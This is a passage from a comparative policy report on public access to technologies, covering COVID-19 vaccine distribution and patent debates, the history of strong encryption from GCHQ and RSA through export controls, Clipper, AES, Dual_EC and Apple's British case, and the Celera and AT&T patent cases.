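State ownership did not guarantee a low price. China's state-owned Sinopharm charged upper-middle-income countries more than Pfizer did. Chinese vaccines did reach many of these countries first and were easier to store than Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines, but were generally less effective in trials.

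A private company, Johnson & Johnson's Janssen, delivered about 208 million recorded doses to low-income countries, more than any other producer and over a third of its total deliveries. Pfizer and Moderna together sent 84 million, the two big Chinese producers 71 million, and Oxford–AstraZeneca 50 million. Janssen had signed a large contract with the African Union and also supplied COVAX, the international programme for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines. But it entered the market later than Pfizer and Moderna, so its total overstates how much it helped poor countries in early 2021.

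The Oxford vaccine shows that a public developer could use a licence to widen access. Public and charitable sources had provided 97% to 99% of the identifiable funding for the research behind it, according to *Who funded the research behind the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine?* (2021). Oxford gave AstraZeneca an exclusive licence, and the company promised to sell the vaccine at no profit during the pandemic. The Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses, received the right and the know-how to make it for poorer countries.

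AstraZeneca's no-profit promise didn't produce equal prices. Transparency International's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) found an average price of $7.81 in the company's contracts with upper-middle-income countries and $6.26 in those with high-income countries. Prices could differ even without profit because production costs varied between factories. Some rich buyers had also helped pay for development and production.

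Cuba's vaccines and Corbevax are smaller cases. Cuba had fully vaccinated more than 80% of its people by the end of 2021, almost entirely with its own vaccines, so a middle-income state with an established vaccine industry could avoid waiting for foreign suppliers. It exported relatively little, and its vaccines lacked the WHO approval that COVAX required. Scientists at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine designed Corbevax to be cheap and easy to make, but they had little funding compared with the large companies, and India approved it only in December 2021.

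### How advance orders created a queue

Governments ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. These advance purchase agreements gave companies the confidence to build production lines early, and also determined which countries got doses first.

Suppose a factory plans to make 50 million doses a month from January. A rich country has ordered 300 million, and a group of poor countries later orders 100 million. If all goes well, the poor countries get their first doses in July. But if the factory makes only half the planned amount through June, it will still owe the rich country 150 million doses and need three more months at full output to supply them. The poor countries would then get their first doses in October, while the rich country would have been receiving some since January.

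Vaccine companies often supplied several buyers at once, but Lalani and colleagues report that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, bought 51% of doses in advance. COVAX could not compete on equal terms because it had to raise money from donors before it could sign large orders.

Alonso Ruiz and colleagues estimate that public support for COVID-19 vaccine development totaled $51.1 billion, including these advance orders. Lalani and colleagues calculate that the US government alone spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines up to March 2022. About 92% of this was spent on buying doses, including a billion Pfizer doses for other countries at a much reduced price.

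A funder has the most bargaining power before it pays. American research grants traditionally set no conditions on the price of resulting products or on supplying poor countries, and they leave patents and licences to the recipients. A company that receives such a grant has no legal duty to supply anyone the terms don't cover. The US government negotiated early doses for Americans, but it did not secure a lasting low price even for them. Pfizer's price to the government rose from $19.50 per dose in 2020 to $30.48 for a 2022 booster, and the company then announced a commercial price of $110 to $130. Estimates of the manufacturing cost range from $1 to $3 per dose.

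Companies also obtained terms that limited sharing. *Pandemic Agreement Must Include Levers to Redirect Pharmaceutical Industry Behaviour During Pandemics* lists restrictions on where companies would produce doses and whether buyers could pass them on. A country might therefore need the manufacturer's permission to give away surplus doses.

The defence of these contracts is that stricter ones might have caused delays. According to *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic*, the US government gave companies control of the patents to persuade them to take part. AstraZeneca agreed to a no-profit promise and was still among the fastest to win approvals, which suggests that a company can accept access terms and still move quickly. But AstraZeneca is only one company, and it had a university partner, so its example is limited evidence of how the others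 would have responded to such terms.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities founded in 2017, did attach conditions to its funding, with mixed results. It invested $1.4 billion in COVID-19 vaccines, including those from Oxford, Moderna and Novavax, and asked for fair access in return. National governments then signed their own deals with the same companies, which gave them claims on doses that CEPI had hoped to share. CEPI's conditions therefore depended on governments' willingness to respect them.

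### COVAX and India's export halt

By mid-March 2021, about 67 countries, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, had reported no vaccinations, according to *COVID-19 and Global Distributive Justice*. COVAX had planned to deliver about 2 billion doses that year, enough to cover at least 20% of the population in the poorer countries it served. It delivered more than 900 million and did not reach 1 billion until January 2022.

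COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute for its early supply. When a severe wave of infections hit India in March 2021, the government halted most vaccine exports to keep doses at home. UNICEF estimated that COVAX was about 190 million doses short by the end of June. India announced in September that exports would resume, but the Serum Institute did not restart deliveries to COVAX until late November.

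The licence that did the most to bring cheap vaccine to poorer countries also concentrated their supply in one country. The export halt saved lives in India, where the Delta variant was spreading and most people were unvaccinated. Other governments with less need also held on to doses. The United States exported very few in early 2021, and Italy blocked a shipment of AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

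Other suppliers also fell short. Some companies did not meet their contracts with COVAX, and some donated doses arrived close to their expiry date (Watson et al.).

### How many deaths wider access would have prevented

Watson and colleagues modelled the first year of vaccination in 185 countries and territories, leaving out China. For each one, they used the number of deaths to infer how quickly the virus was spreading over time. They then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the extra deaths.

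Vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths, based on official COVID-19 death counts. Many countries recorded few of their COVID-19 deaths, so a second estimate was based on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected in a normal year. That estimate was 19.8 million deaths prevented, out of 31.4 million that would have occurred without vaccines.

The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many countries relaxed restrictions because people were vaccinated, and would probably have kept them longer otherwise. The 19.8 million figure is therefore likely too high an estimate of what vaccines alone achieved, particularly in rich countries.

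Only about 180,000 of the prevented deaths were in low-income countries. Meeting COVAX's 20% target would have prevented another 82,000 deaths there, or 45% more. Meeting the WHO's 40% target instead would have prevented another 200,000 there, more than doubling the number prevented. Across all countries, meeting the WHO target would have prevented about 599,000 more deaths, most of them in lower-middle-income countries.

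These losses are large, but more doses alone would not have prevented most of the deaths in the poorest countries. The model estimates about 1.1 million excess deaths there from the start of the pandemic, and meeting the WHO target would have prevented less than a fifth of them. Low-income countries have young populations, and many deaths came before any realistic vaccination campaign could have reached people. The estimates are also least certain for these countries. An estimate based only on official death counts is that vaccines prevented about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries, a ninth of the main estimate.

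### Patents, factories or export bans

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Supporters argued that companies were using these rights to block capable manufacturers. *Global regulatory reforms* reports that many producers in developing countries were ready to make the vaccines that the United States had funded, but that company policies or the terms of the US programme prevented them from doing so. The US government later shared some of its own technology through a World Health Organization pool, but did not share any mRNA patents.

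Drug companies replied that the real obstacle was making the vaccines. A patent describes an invention, but a manufacturer also needs trained staff, scarce ingredients, tests that satisfy regulators, and many details that companies keep secret. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and no other company brought a copy to market in 2021.

Sputnik V is even better evidence for the companies' view. Its developer signed agreements with 39 manufacturers, the largest network of any vaccine in Alonso Ruiz and colleagues' study, and planned for many of them to make the vaccine from start to finish. Production and quality problems still kept deliveries low. Novavax used a well-established type of vaccine and had public funding, but it got its first approval 448 days after Sputnik V.

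The Serum Institute had permission, know-how and large factories, and it produced vaccines at enormous scale. But the export halt kept its doses from most poorer countries between March and November 2021.

Each obstacle mattered at a different time. In early 2021 the world had too few doses, and advance orders and export bans determined who got them. Suspending patents then would have helped little that year, because a new plant takes many months to set up. Patents and secrecy mattered more in 2020, when companies chose their partners. If funders had required companies then to teach manufacturers on several continents how to make the vaccines, output might have been higher by late 2021, and one government's export ban would have done less damage.

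Supply stopped being the main limit on vaccination during 2022. The South African company Aspen got a licence that March to sell Janssen's vaccine under its own brand, but it received no orders in the following months. By then, many countries had more doses than they could deliver or people wanted.

### The patent waiver and the mRNA programme

The WTO agreed a compromise waiver in June 2022, 20 months after the original request. For five years, it lets developing countries authorise companies to make COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and export any quantity to other eligible countries. It does not cover treatments or tests, and no country is known to have used it. The waiver is a poor test of what a broader one might have achieved in 2020, because it came when vaccine was plentiful and did little to give new producers the know-how they lacked, since it does not make companies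 share their manufacturing secrets.

In 2021 the WHO tried to supply the know-how itself by setting up an mRNA programme around Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, which would develop a production process and teach it to manufacturers in other countries. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help, but Afrigen announced in early 2022 that it had made a small quantity of vaccine without them, based on Moderna's published sequence. Turning a laboratory batch into an approved vaccine is much harder, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines was already falling. The programme has since trained about 15 partners and moved on to other diseases, but it is not known to have brought a vaccine to market.

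### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments have tried to settle the terms of access before the next pandemic. The WHO reports that its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement requires members to develop policies on including access conditions in publicly funded research contracts. This would address the main omission in the American grants, though each government decides what the conditions are.

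Under the most ambitious part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In exchange, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. The World Health Assembly failed to finish the annex setting out how this would work in May 2026 and allowed another year for it.

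*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. African countries want to keep control of their samples and raw data and to bind users to share benefits from an early stage. The EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with several ways to get access. Both proposals include binding contracts, but governments disagree about how much the annex should fix in advance. More than 80 countries backed detailed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries feared that obligations on every user from the first stage of research would slow science and push companies to get their samples elsewhere.

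Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, also doubts that controlling samples gives much bargaining power. Companies can often find the same pathogen in another country, and tracing who used which sequence is difficult. Love would impose the obligations when a company seeks approval for a product or sells it. COVID-19 supports the doubt about bargaining power, because Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and vaccine makers worldwide could use it without signing anything. But the governments with the most power over sales are those of large, rich markets, and poor countries would depend on them to use it on their behalf, whereas they can withhold a sample themselves.

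Developing countries again pressed for binding contracts with pharmaceutical companies in September 2026 (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments still intend to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

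Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States was the largest public investor in COVID-19 vaccine research, and its contracts had the most influence on where the first mRNA doses went. It left the WHO in January 2026, and the agreement will not bind it unless US policy changes.

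## Who gave the public strong encryption?

Academics, companies and independent programmers gave the public strong encryption, often against the wishes of intelligence agencies. Britain's GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, found the most important ideas first but kept them secret until 1997. Public grants paid for some of the open work, and a US agency later chose the standard that now protects most encrypted data. Encryption software costs almost nothing to copy, so unlike vaccines it was never in short supply. Secrecy, patents, export rules and the difficulty of using early programs limited access instead.

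### Secret keys and public keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In secret-key encryption, the sender and the recipient use the same key. If the key is 3 and the rule is to move each letter that many places forward in the alphabet, CAB becomes FDE, and the recipient moves each letter back. Modern secret-key ciphers use much more complicated rules, but both people still have to share a key before they can write safely. An army can send keys by courier, but a bank with a million online customers cannot. The number of keys also grows quickly. If 1,000 people all want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair.

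In public-key encryption, each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. This works because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but if the primes are large enough, nobody has found a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer.

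Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, the best-known method, works. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, which in this example is also 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private number is 7, because the exponent times 7, or 21, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could also work out the 7, so real RSA keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

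Public-key methods are slow, so browsers and messaging apps use them to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with a faster secret-key cipher.

### GCHQ and the American academics

James Ellis of GCHQ started from the military version of the key problem, which was that the armed forces in the 1960s struggled to manage the huge number of keys they needed. Everyone assumed that secure communication was impossible without a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient, having added the noise, could subtract it.

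Ellis realized that the recipient could take part in the encryption, and in 1970 he proved that this could work for written messages. He imagined three enormous tables that anyone could own. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends that entry back. The recipient then uses the entry and the secret number to look up the message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper without the secret number cannot recover the message.

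Such tables would be impossibly large, so GCHQ needed a calculation that did the same job. Clifford Cocks described one, essentially RSA, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found another method, and then a simpler one that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

GCHQ published none of this at first. Ellis explains that scientists usually gain by publishing first, but that cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. He died in 1997, shortly before GCHQ made the work public.

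Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, with a method of agreeing keys almost identical to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced RSA, named after their initials. The National Science Foundation (NSF) partly funded Diffie and Hellman, and both the NSF and the US Navy's research office supported the MIT work. But the academics chose the problem and decided to publish, so this counts as private-led development with public money. The government and academic researchers differed mainly in who controlled publication.

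GCHQ's secrecy delayed public access to RSA by about three and a half years, although it kept Cocks's note secret from 1973 to 1997. The secrecy protected very little after 1977, when anyone could read the method in an American paper.

It may also have limited what GCHQ did with the idea. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a way to manage keys, and never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Ellis's account contradicts the first claim, because he began with the problem of managing keys. He does not mention GCHQ thinking of signatures, which online banking and shopping later needed as much as secrecy.

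### Attempts to stop publication

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, tried to keep the new research from spreading. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) describes how the agency told a National Science Foundation official in 1977 that it had exclusive legal control over cryptography research, then backed down when he challenged this. The same year, an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference at Cornell University that presenting papers on encryption could break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two patent applications from outside the government, and withdrew both orders after public protests.

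A voluntary system worked better for a while. Many academics agreed to send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them.

Patents also restricted access. MIT patented RSA in the United States, so companies there needed a licence to use it until 2000. RSA's inventors had published the method before applying for the patent, which ruled out patents in most other countries. For part of the 1990s, American software companies therefore had to pay for a method that Europeans could use for free.

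### Shorter keys

A secret key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. US policy kept keys short in many products.

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards asked for designs for a cipher that both government and business could use. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. According to Leung, IBM cut the key's length by more than half, to 56 bits, because the NSA insisted. The NSA also helped change part of the cipher's internal design, and many people wrongly suspected sabotage. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had already known about the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The short key still left DES open to an attacker with enough computing power to try every key.

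Export versions were weaker still. The US government classified encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad, and from 1992 it readily approved keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for North America and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The difference is enormous for an attacker who can try one billion keys a second:

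| Key length | Example | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export software in the 1990s | About 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | About 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | About 38 million years |
| 128 bits | Shortest key in today's standard, AES | About 10,000 billion billion years |

An attacker who tries every possible key will, on average, find the right one halfway through. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a Data Encryption Standard (DES) key in under three days.

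### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported munitions. They closed the case in 1996 without charges. Printed books did not need an export licence, so PGP's supporters published its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

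PGP was free and strong, but most people could not use it. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested it on 12 people in 1999, only four signed and encrypted an email correctly within 90 minutes.

The Clinton administration had meanwhile offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. It would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key and a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold one half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves and listen in, however long the encryption key was.

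Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and foreign customers had little reason to want a product that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade government access. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip's key to investigators, but its checksum was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a fake one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make calls that the stored keys would not unlock. The government soon gave up on the chip. Britain considered a similar policy. Before the 1997 election, GCHQ was urging ministers to outlaw public-key encryption unless the government held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

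### The end of the export rules

In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that didn't face US export restrictions. Members of Congress proposed bills to relax the restrictions, and researchers challenged the restrictions in court as limits on free speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

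Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but motivated users could still get it. A foreign government or a careful criminal could use PGP, while someone who used the browser already on their computer got only 40-bit encryption. The rules also slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States, where they did not formally apply, partly because companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product.

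Some software continued to support weak export-grade encryption after the export rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to weaknesses discovered in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

### An open contest for a free standard

The best case for state leadership in encryption is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES. In 1997, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, opened a contest to researchers worldwide. Entrants had to agree that, if their design won, anyone could use it without royalties. NIST published the 15 acceptable designs it received and invited cryptographers to break them. After two rounds of public analysis, it chose a cipher by two Belgians,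 Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the standard in 2001.

AES is now the most widely used secret-key cipher and has held up well. An improved attack that Anthropic found with an AI model in 2026 works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. A government could therefore give the whole world strong encryption for free, once it let outsiders design the cipher and published its reasons for choosing it. NIST also gave software companies a standard they could all adopt without fearing a patent claim, which no single company could easily have done.

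### Dual_EC and the unexplained constants

Five years later the same agency, NIST, approved a design with a backdoor. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and a standard that NIST published in 2006 included a generator called Dual_EC, which relied on two constants that the NSA had supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number linking them, and could use it with a short stretch of the generator's output to predict everything it produced next, including keys.

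Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Cook (2026) states in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor in the generator, and few cryptographers would disagree. RSA Security, a private company that grew out of the MIT patent, had helped spread Dual_EC by making it the default in one of its products. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so, though the company denied knowingly weakening its products.

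Dual_EC made people more suspicious of other constants from the NSA. An American standard from 2000 had recommended particular curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key encryption with shorter keys than RSA. A formula turned an arbitrary starting number, or seed, into a constant that defined each curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The formula stopped anyone from choosing the constant directly, but the NSA could in theory have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

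In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds, whose origin had been unknown, came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and traced the seed of the most popular curve, P-256, to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

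This leaves very little room for a trick. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness by searching through about a thousand billion billion seeds. The NSA had only about a billion to pick from, even if it could choose among 16 valid seeds for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years. It is still unclear why about half the valid seeds in the sequence never appeared in the standard. But Valsorda now recommends these curves over the main alternative, which Bernstein designed. Most specialists had trusted them all along, and the NSA could have spared everyone else more than two decades of doubt by publishing a short explanation in 2000.

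### Free certificates and encrypted apps

Strong encryption was legal and free by the early 2000s, but most web traffic still didn't use it. A website needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. Without one, an attacker could substitute a different key. Companies charged about ten to several hundred dollars a year for a certificate, and installing it took some skill.

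Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free and lets software install and renew them automatically. Its founders came from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, and technology companies paid most of the early costs. The encrypted share of pages that Firefox users loaded rose from about 40% when the service opened to about 80% in early 2020. Free certificates were one cause of the increase. Snowden's leaks had also made companies take surveillance more seriously, and browsers had started to label unencrypted sites as insecure.

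Messaging apps solved PGP's usability problem by making the choices for users. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users, so only the people in a conversation could read it. Users did not have to create a key or even know what one was. WhatsApp used a free protocol from the small group behind the Signal app. Part of the US government found this technology inconvenient, but another part was again supporting it. The group had received nearly $3 million from a fund that the government pays for to help people avoid censorship and surveillance.

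### Police access and Apple's British case

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading its customers' messages even when a judge orders it to. This is a serious problem for the police, because messages can be the main evidence in cases of terrorism, drug trafficking or child abuse. Companies also cannot search for abuse images in data they cannot read. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson also argued that elected governments and judges, rather than technology companies, should make such decisions.

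Officials have sometimes overstated how much encryption hinders the police. In 2017 the US Justice Department said that encryption had kept the FBI out of about 7,500 devices that year, a figure Leung repeats. The FBI admitted in 2018 that it had counted many devices more than once, and an internal estimate reportedly put the total between 1,000 and 2,000. The police can also sometimes get around encryption by hacking. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, which led to more than 6,500 arrests. But hacking is expensive and would not help in most ordinary cases.

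The main objection to built-in access is that other people can use it too. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of US phone companies, including systems the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

Several European governments tried to expand their access to private messages in 2025 and met opposition. In March the French National Assembly rejected a proposal to make messaging services give investigators access to encrypted conversations. In November EU governments dropped a plan to make companies scan private messages for child abuse images, though they still wanted to let companies scan voluntarily.

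Britain's dispute with Apple concerned stored data. Apple normally holds the keys to much of what its customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, including phone backups. Its optional Advanced Data Protection keeps those keys only on the customer's devices. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025, as Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) recounts, Apple stopped offering the protection to new British users and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off.

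The original order reportedly covered users worldwide. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October, the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. As of November 2026, customers outside Britain could still turn on the protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

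For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that a notice existed and found that the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

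British users can still encrypt their files with free software before uploading them, and the government would find it much harder to take that software away. But few people will take this extra step, so a government can reduce access for millions of users by pressuring one company.

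## What explains the differences between the six technologies?

Billions of people now use GPS and strong encryption for free, although GPS was a state project and public encryption was mostly a private one. Nuclear power, like GPS, has been under government control, but it has reached far fewer people.

These ratings cover the five parts of access in 2026, except for the vaccine ratings, which cover COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Satellite imaging has two rows because people could get free, coarse images and detailed commercial ones on very different terms.

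| Technology | Who can use it | Price | Quality | Wait | Security | Who set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | The Pentagon at first; White House policy since 1996 |
| Internet | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | US agencies until 1995; companies under national law since |
| Satellite images, public | Good | Good | Mixed | Poor | Good | US government; EOSAT from 1985; US government again, and the EU for its own images |
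| Satellite images, detailed | Mixed | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Governments, in secret, for decades; then mainly companies, under licences and government contracts |
| Nuclear power | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | The US and Soviet governments at first; later all exporting governments |
| Vaccines | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Companies and rich governments by contract in 2020; governments again through export bans in 2021 |
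| Encryption | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed | Intelligence agencies until 1976; patent holders and export officials until 2000; mostly software authors since |

Quality compares what ordinary users get with what the best-placed users get. Security is how hard it is for a supplier or government to withdraw access. The ratings for waiting depend on the urgency of the need as well as the length of the wait. Landsat images became free 36 years after the first satellite, and WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages 40 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Poor countries waited much less time for COVID-19 vaccines, but people died in the meantime.

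These ratings are all judgements. For example, someone who runs their own encryption software has very secure access, while an iCloud customer in Britain does not.

### Five explanations

Six technologies are too few to separate five explanations statistically, because there would be 32 possible combinations even if each explanation either applied or didn't. But a single case can still show where an explanation fails.

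Whether a technology was in state or private hands explains less about who gained access than people on either side of the argument tend to assume. Public satellite images are the best evidence that state ownership widens access, since EOSAT, a private company, charged $4,400 for a Landsat scene that the US government now gives away. Encryption is evidence against it, because the British intelligence agency GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret, while American academics discovered it independently and published it.

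Access terms explain the differences better. After Landsat images became free in 2008, the number of scenes supplied each day rose about a hundredfold, although the owner, the satellites and the archive stayed the same. But access terms are an incomplete explanation. Sputnik V had production problems despite its many manufacturing agreements. Access terms also don't explain why developers chose them. CERN and the University of Minnesota were both public institutions, but they chose different licences for the Web and Gopher.

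Marginal cost helps explain the contrast between GPS and nuclear power. An extra GPS user costs the operator nothing, while every extra country that wants nuclear power needs its own power station or a connection to someone else's. Detailed satellite images are the main exception, because companies charge for them and sometimes withhold them even though another copy costs almost nothing. A low marginal cost makes free access possible, but the supplier still has to decide to offer it. When marginal cost is high, somebody has to pay for each reactor or dose, so poor users need a lender or donor even if the licence is free.

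Having several independent suppliers mainly makes access more secure. Competition from foreign satellites, for example, led the United States to narrow its powers over commercial images. But the number of suppliers doesn't explain everything, since the poorest countries got COVID-19 vaccines last even though many producers were selling doses. Separate companies can also depend on the same government. Planet and Vantor, for example, both need American licences.

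The last explanation is that authorities restrict a technology when it depends on physical assets they can control. Vermeer classifies nuclear technology and the internet as having controllable physical assets, and encryption products as having none. Nuclear power fits this explanation well, because exporters could refuse to sell enrichment plants. GPS does not fit, because the US government stopped degrading the signal even though it owned the satellites.

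Governments seem readier to share a dual-use technology when they can hold back only the dangerous part. Regional jamming let the US government deny GPS to enemies without denying it to everyone, and nuclear exporters sold reactors without enrichment plants. The Clipper chip was a failed attempt to apply this approach to encryption.

Physical control can also make up for a lack of control over software. Vermeer describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, once refused a US government request to change its protocols in ways that would make lawful surveillance easier. Governments had more success with the networks' equipment.

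### Celera and the public genome project

Owners usually choose the terms, so it is hard to tell whether ownership or the terms matter more. The sequencing of the human genome helps, because a public project and a private company worked on the same genes at about the same time. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared what happened to the genes that each sequenced first.

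The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and from 1996 required laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, started sequencing in 1999 and published a draft genome in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, and the project finished this work in 2003.

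Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera had sequenced first. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. Companies and laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Some of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, so Williams adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001. Williams also followed individual genes and found that research increased once Celera's restrictions ended. A third test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would be in, so the timing was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of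 publications each year, but scientists still knew less about the later group years afterwards. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

This is good evidence that the terms mattered, since the genes did not change when they became public. It is much weaker evidence against private involvement. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If they were right, Celera may have made the whole genome available sooner while slowing research on the genes it held. Williams suggests that a government could have gotten the faster sequencing without the slowdown in research by paying Celera a lump sum to make its data public.

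### AT&T's patents

The US government took a different approach with AT&T, whose Bell System provided most American telephone service and made its own equipment. In 1949 the government sued to break up the company. The Department of Defense, which relied on research at Bell Labs, lobbied to keep it whole. A 1956 settlement left AT&T intact but required it to license its existing patents for free and barred it from industries other than telecommunications. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. AT&T had typically charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net price.

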